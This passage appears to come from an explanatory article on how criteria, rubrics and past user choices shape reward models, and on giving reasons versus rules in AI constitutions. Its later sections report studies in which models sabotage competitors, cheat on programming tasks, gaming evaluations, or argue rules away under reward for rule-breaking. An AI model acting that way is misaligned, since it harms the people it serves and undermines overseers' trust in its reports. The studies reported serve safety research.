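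Yu and colleagues found that an incomplete criterion can be worse than a vague one. They gave RewardAnything different criteria for the RM-Bench pairs in which the wrong answer has the richer style. The model chose correctly less often with "Good responses should be accurate and detailed" than with "Good responses are preferred", presumably because the first criterion favored detail, which the wrong answers had more of, without ranking it below accuracy. A criterion that listed its priorities in order worked best. The model was right 81.6% of the time when told to consider length only between equally correct answers, and 82.5% when told to ignore length altogether.

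The first of these two instructions is more useful than the scores suggest. It keeps a preference for length and states where that preference stops applying, which the data designs in the previous section mostly failed to do. But a reward model that follows criteria well will also follow bad ones. If a developer writes that only length matters, such a model will do more damage than one that follows criteria poorly.

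It therefore matters which model writes the rubric. When Weng and colleagues used an open model instead of GPT-5 to write the rubrics, accuracy with the rubric alone fell from 77.0% to 75.0%. In the part of RewardBench 2 where several answers are equally good, it fell from 91.8% to 80.9%. With all three scores combined, overall accuracy fell by only 0.6 points.

A more capable rubric author can't solve the problem of hidden context. If the prompt is only "How do vaccines work?", GPT-5 has to imagine the user, just as an annotator does. Different annotators imagine different users, so they disagree, which shows that context is missing. A rubric applies one guess to every response during training. If it assumes the user is a beginner, it will penalize technical answers even if a third of the people asking are nurses.

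Even when people agree on the correct criterion, such as clarity, they can disagree about which response satisfies it better. Pan and colleagues applied their rule for combining ratings on separate criteria to people's own ratings from the MultiPref dataset. The result contradicted the same person's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons, but in 28.8% when that person's ratings were replaced with the average of other people's. Using one other person's ratings instead of the average made about as much difference.

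*JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of subjectivity in language-model judges, similarly argues that perceiving a response's qualities more accurately doesn't determine whose standards to apply. It also notes that judges may weigh the same quality differently for different queries. If so, a fixed set of weights for each person, such as "this user likes brevity", would be wrong for some of that person's questions.

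### Showing past choices instead

A user's earlier choices could replace a written criterion. The usual method is to put a few of the user's past preference pairs into the reward model's input, with each response labeled chosen or rejected, and let the model infer what the user likes. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Using Context Is Not Enough* that models trained this way mostly fail to use the labels.

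They gave each model four past choices by a simulated user and asked it to predict a fifth. For the cases it got right, they swapped the chosen and rejected labels on some of the past pairs and left the text unchanged. They kept only swaps after which every simulated user consistent with the new labels would prefer the other response in the fifth choice. The *flip rate* is the share of these cases in which the model changed its prediction. A model that used the labels perfectly would have a flip rate of 100%, but the average was 14.05%.

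The models did make some use of the past pairs. On one dataset, including them raised a model's accuracy on its training examples from 48% to 97%, but the same model was right on only 53% of new examples, barely better than guessing. Wang and colleagues suggest that it relied on shortcuts in the text of the past pairs, such as which questions the user had asked. Near-chance accuracy also helps explain the flip rate. If a model is right about half the time by luck, most of its correct predictions never depended on the labels, so changing the labels has little effect.

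The researchers then added an instruction to pay explicit attention to the labels and work out which traits the user favours. This raised the flip rate from 6.8% to 9.0% on one dataset but lowered it from 20.8% to 8.2% on another, where accuracy also fell slightly. The instruction described how to use the examples but did not state the user's preference. The experiment is therefore evidence against inferring a preference from labelled examples, but provides little evidence about how the model would respond to a direct statement such as "this user values honesty over helpfulness".

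Their alternative is *test-time training*, which changes some of the reward model's parameters for each user just before it scores new responses. In a simplified version, each past choice works like the ordinary training step that Razin and colleagues describe, so a new response gains reward if it resembles the response the user chose more than the one they rejected. Swapping every label makes each past choice move the scores by the same amount in the opposite direction.

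The labels therefore affect the scores, but a strong general preference can still outweigh them. If the model initially scores response A 5 points above response B and the user's history shifts the gap by 3, A still scores higher whichever response the labels favor.

The average flip rate rose to 77.81%. The half-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 53% to 75% on one dataset, but only from 51% to 61% with a larger and more varied set of simulated users. Both models in the study had a billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may be better at using labels in their input.

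Test-time training also brings back spurious transfer on a smaller scale. If a user's four past choices were all long explanations, the update could raise the score of a long answer about the boiling point of water. The effect should be weaker for dissimilar questions, because the model's internal state also depends on the prompt. Wang and colleagues measure whether the model learns the user's preference, but not whether it applies that preference only to the right questions. A written criterion could at least specify which questions the preference applies to.

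### Reasons and rules

No author can foresee every case, so a criterion's wording will eventually fail to fit one. One proposal is to explain a rule's purpose as well as state the rule, so that a model that understands the purpose can exercise judgment in situations the author didn't anticipate. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models that replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

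The constitution also warns that training a model on a narrow rule can teach it something unintended. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the person, might learn to prioritize protecting itself over helping the user. That would be a serious case of a preference generalizing beyond its context. However, the constitution presents this as an argument for Anthropic's approach and doesn't report an experiment that tests it.

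Some evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which trained Claude Sonnet 4 on invented scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, such as sabotaging a competitor. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the AI declined reduced Claude's rate of misconduct in similar tests from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

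A third set of examples showed the AI advising a user who faced an ethical dilemma. These were much less like the tests, where the AI itself had to act, but they worked equally well with far less data. What the AI learned from giving advice evidently carried over to its own actions. But when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution better, misconduct rose to 19%. The quality of the responses therefore mattered a great deal, and the reasons may explain only part of the benefit. The experiments also compare reasons with examples of good behaviour, not with explicitly stated rules.

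In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) wrote three constitutions with the same five rules, including rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. The first gave no reasons, the second said that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived four of the rules from the fifth, loyalty to America. They trained a 20-billion-parameter model on each constitution, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for breaking the rules. The kind of reason made little difference to how often the models gave harmful answers, cheated on programming tasks or argued that a rule didn't apply.

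This result weakens the general claim that reasons help, but it comes from one small model and one initial training run per constitution. The reasons were also unusual. In the third constitution, the reason for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust, and this reason gives little guidance about what counts as harm. Khursheed and colleagues cite an earlier study by Li and colleagues in which explaining the values behind rules did make a model less likely to reinterpret the rules.

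All of these experiments trained policies, so they don't show whether a reward model applies a criterion more sensibly when it is given a reason. In a related comparison, Kutasov and colleagues selected training examples using either a language model explicitly told to check that the AI hadn't misbehaved or the reward model from Claude's ordinary training. The reward model's selection gave worse results, which they attribute to its poor calibration for this kind of situation. Here a criterion stated without a reason worked better than preferences learned in another context.

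Giving the reward model the reason for a criterion should help most when the criterion, taken literally, favours the wrong answer. For example, when users ask at what temperature water boils, "Prefer short answers" favours "100 °C at sea level" for all of them. If the criterion is instead "Prefer short answers, because this user is cooking and needs a figure to work with", the reward model has grounds to prefer a slightly longer answer when the user mentions being high in the mountains, where water boils at a lower temperature.
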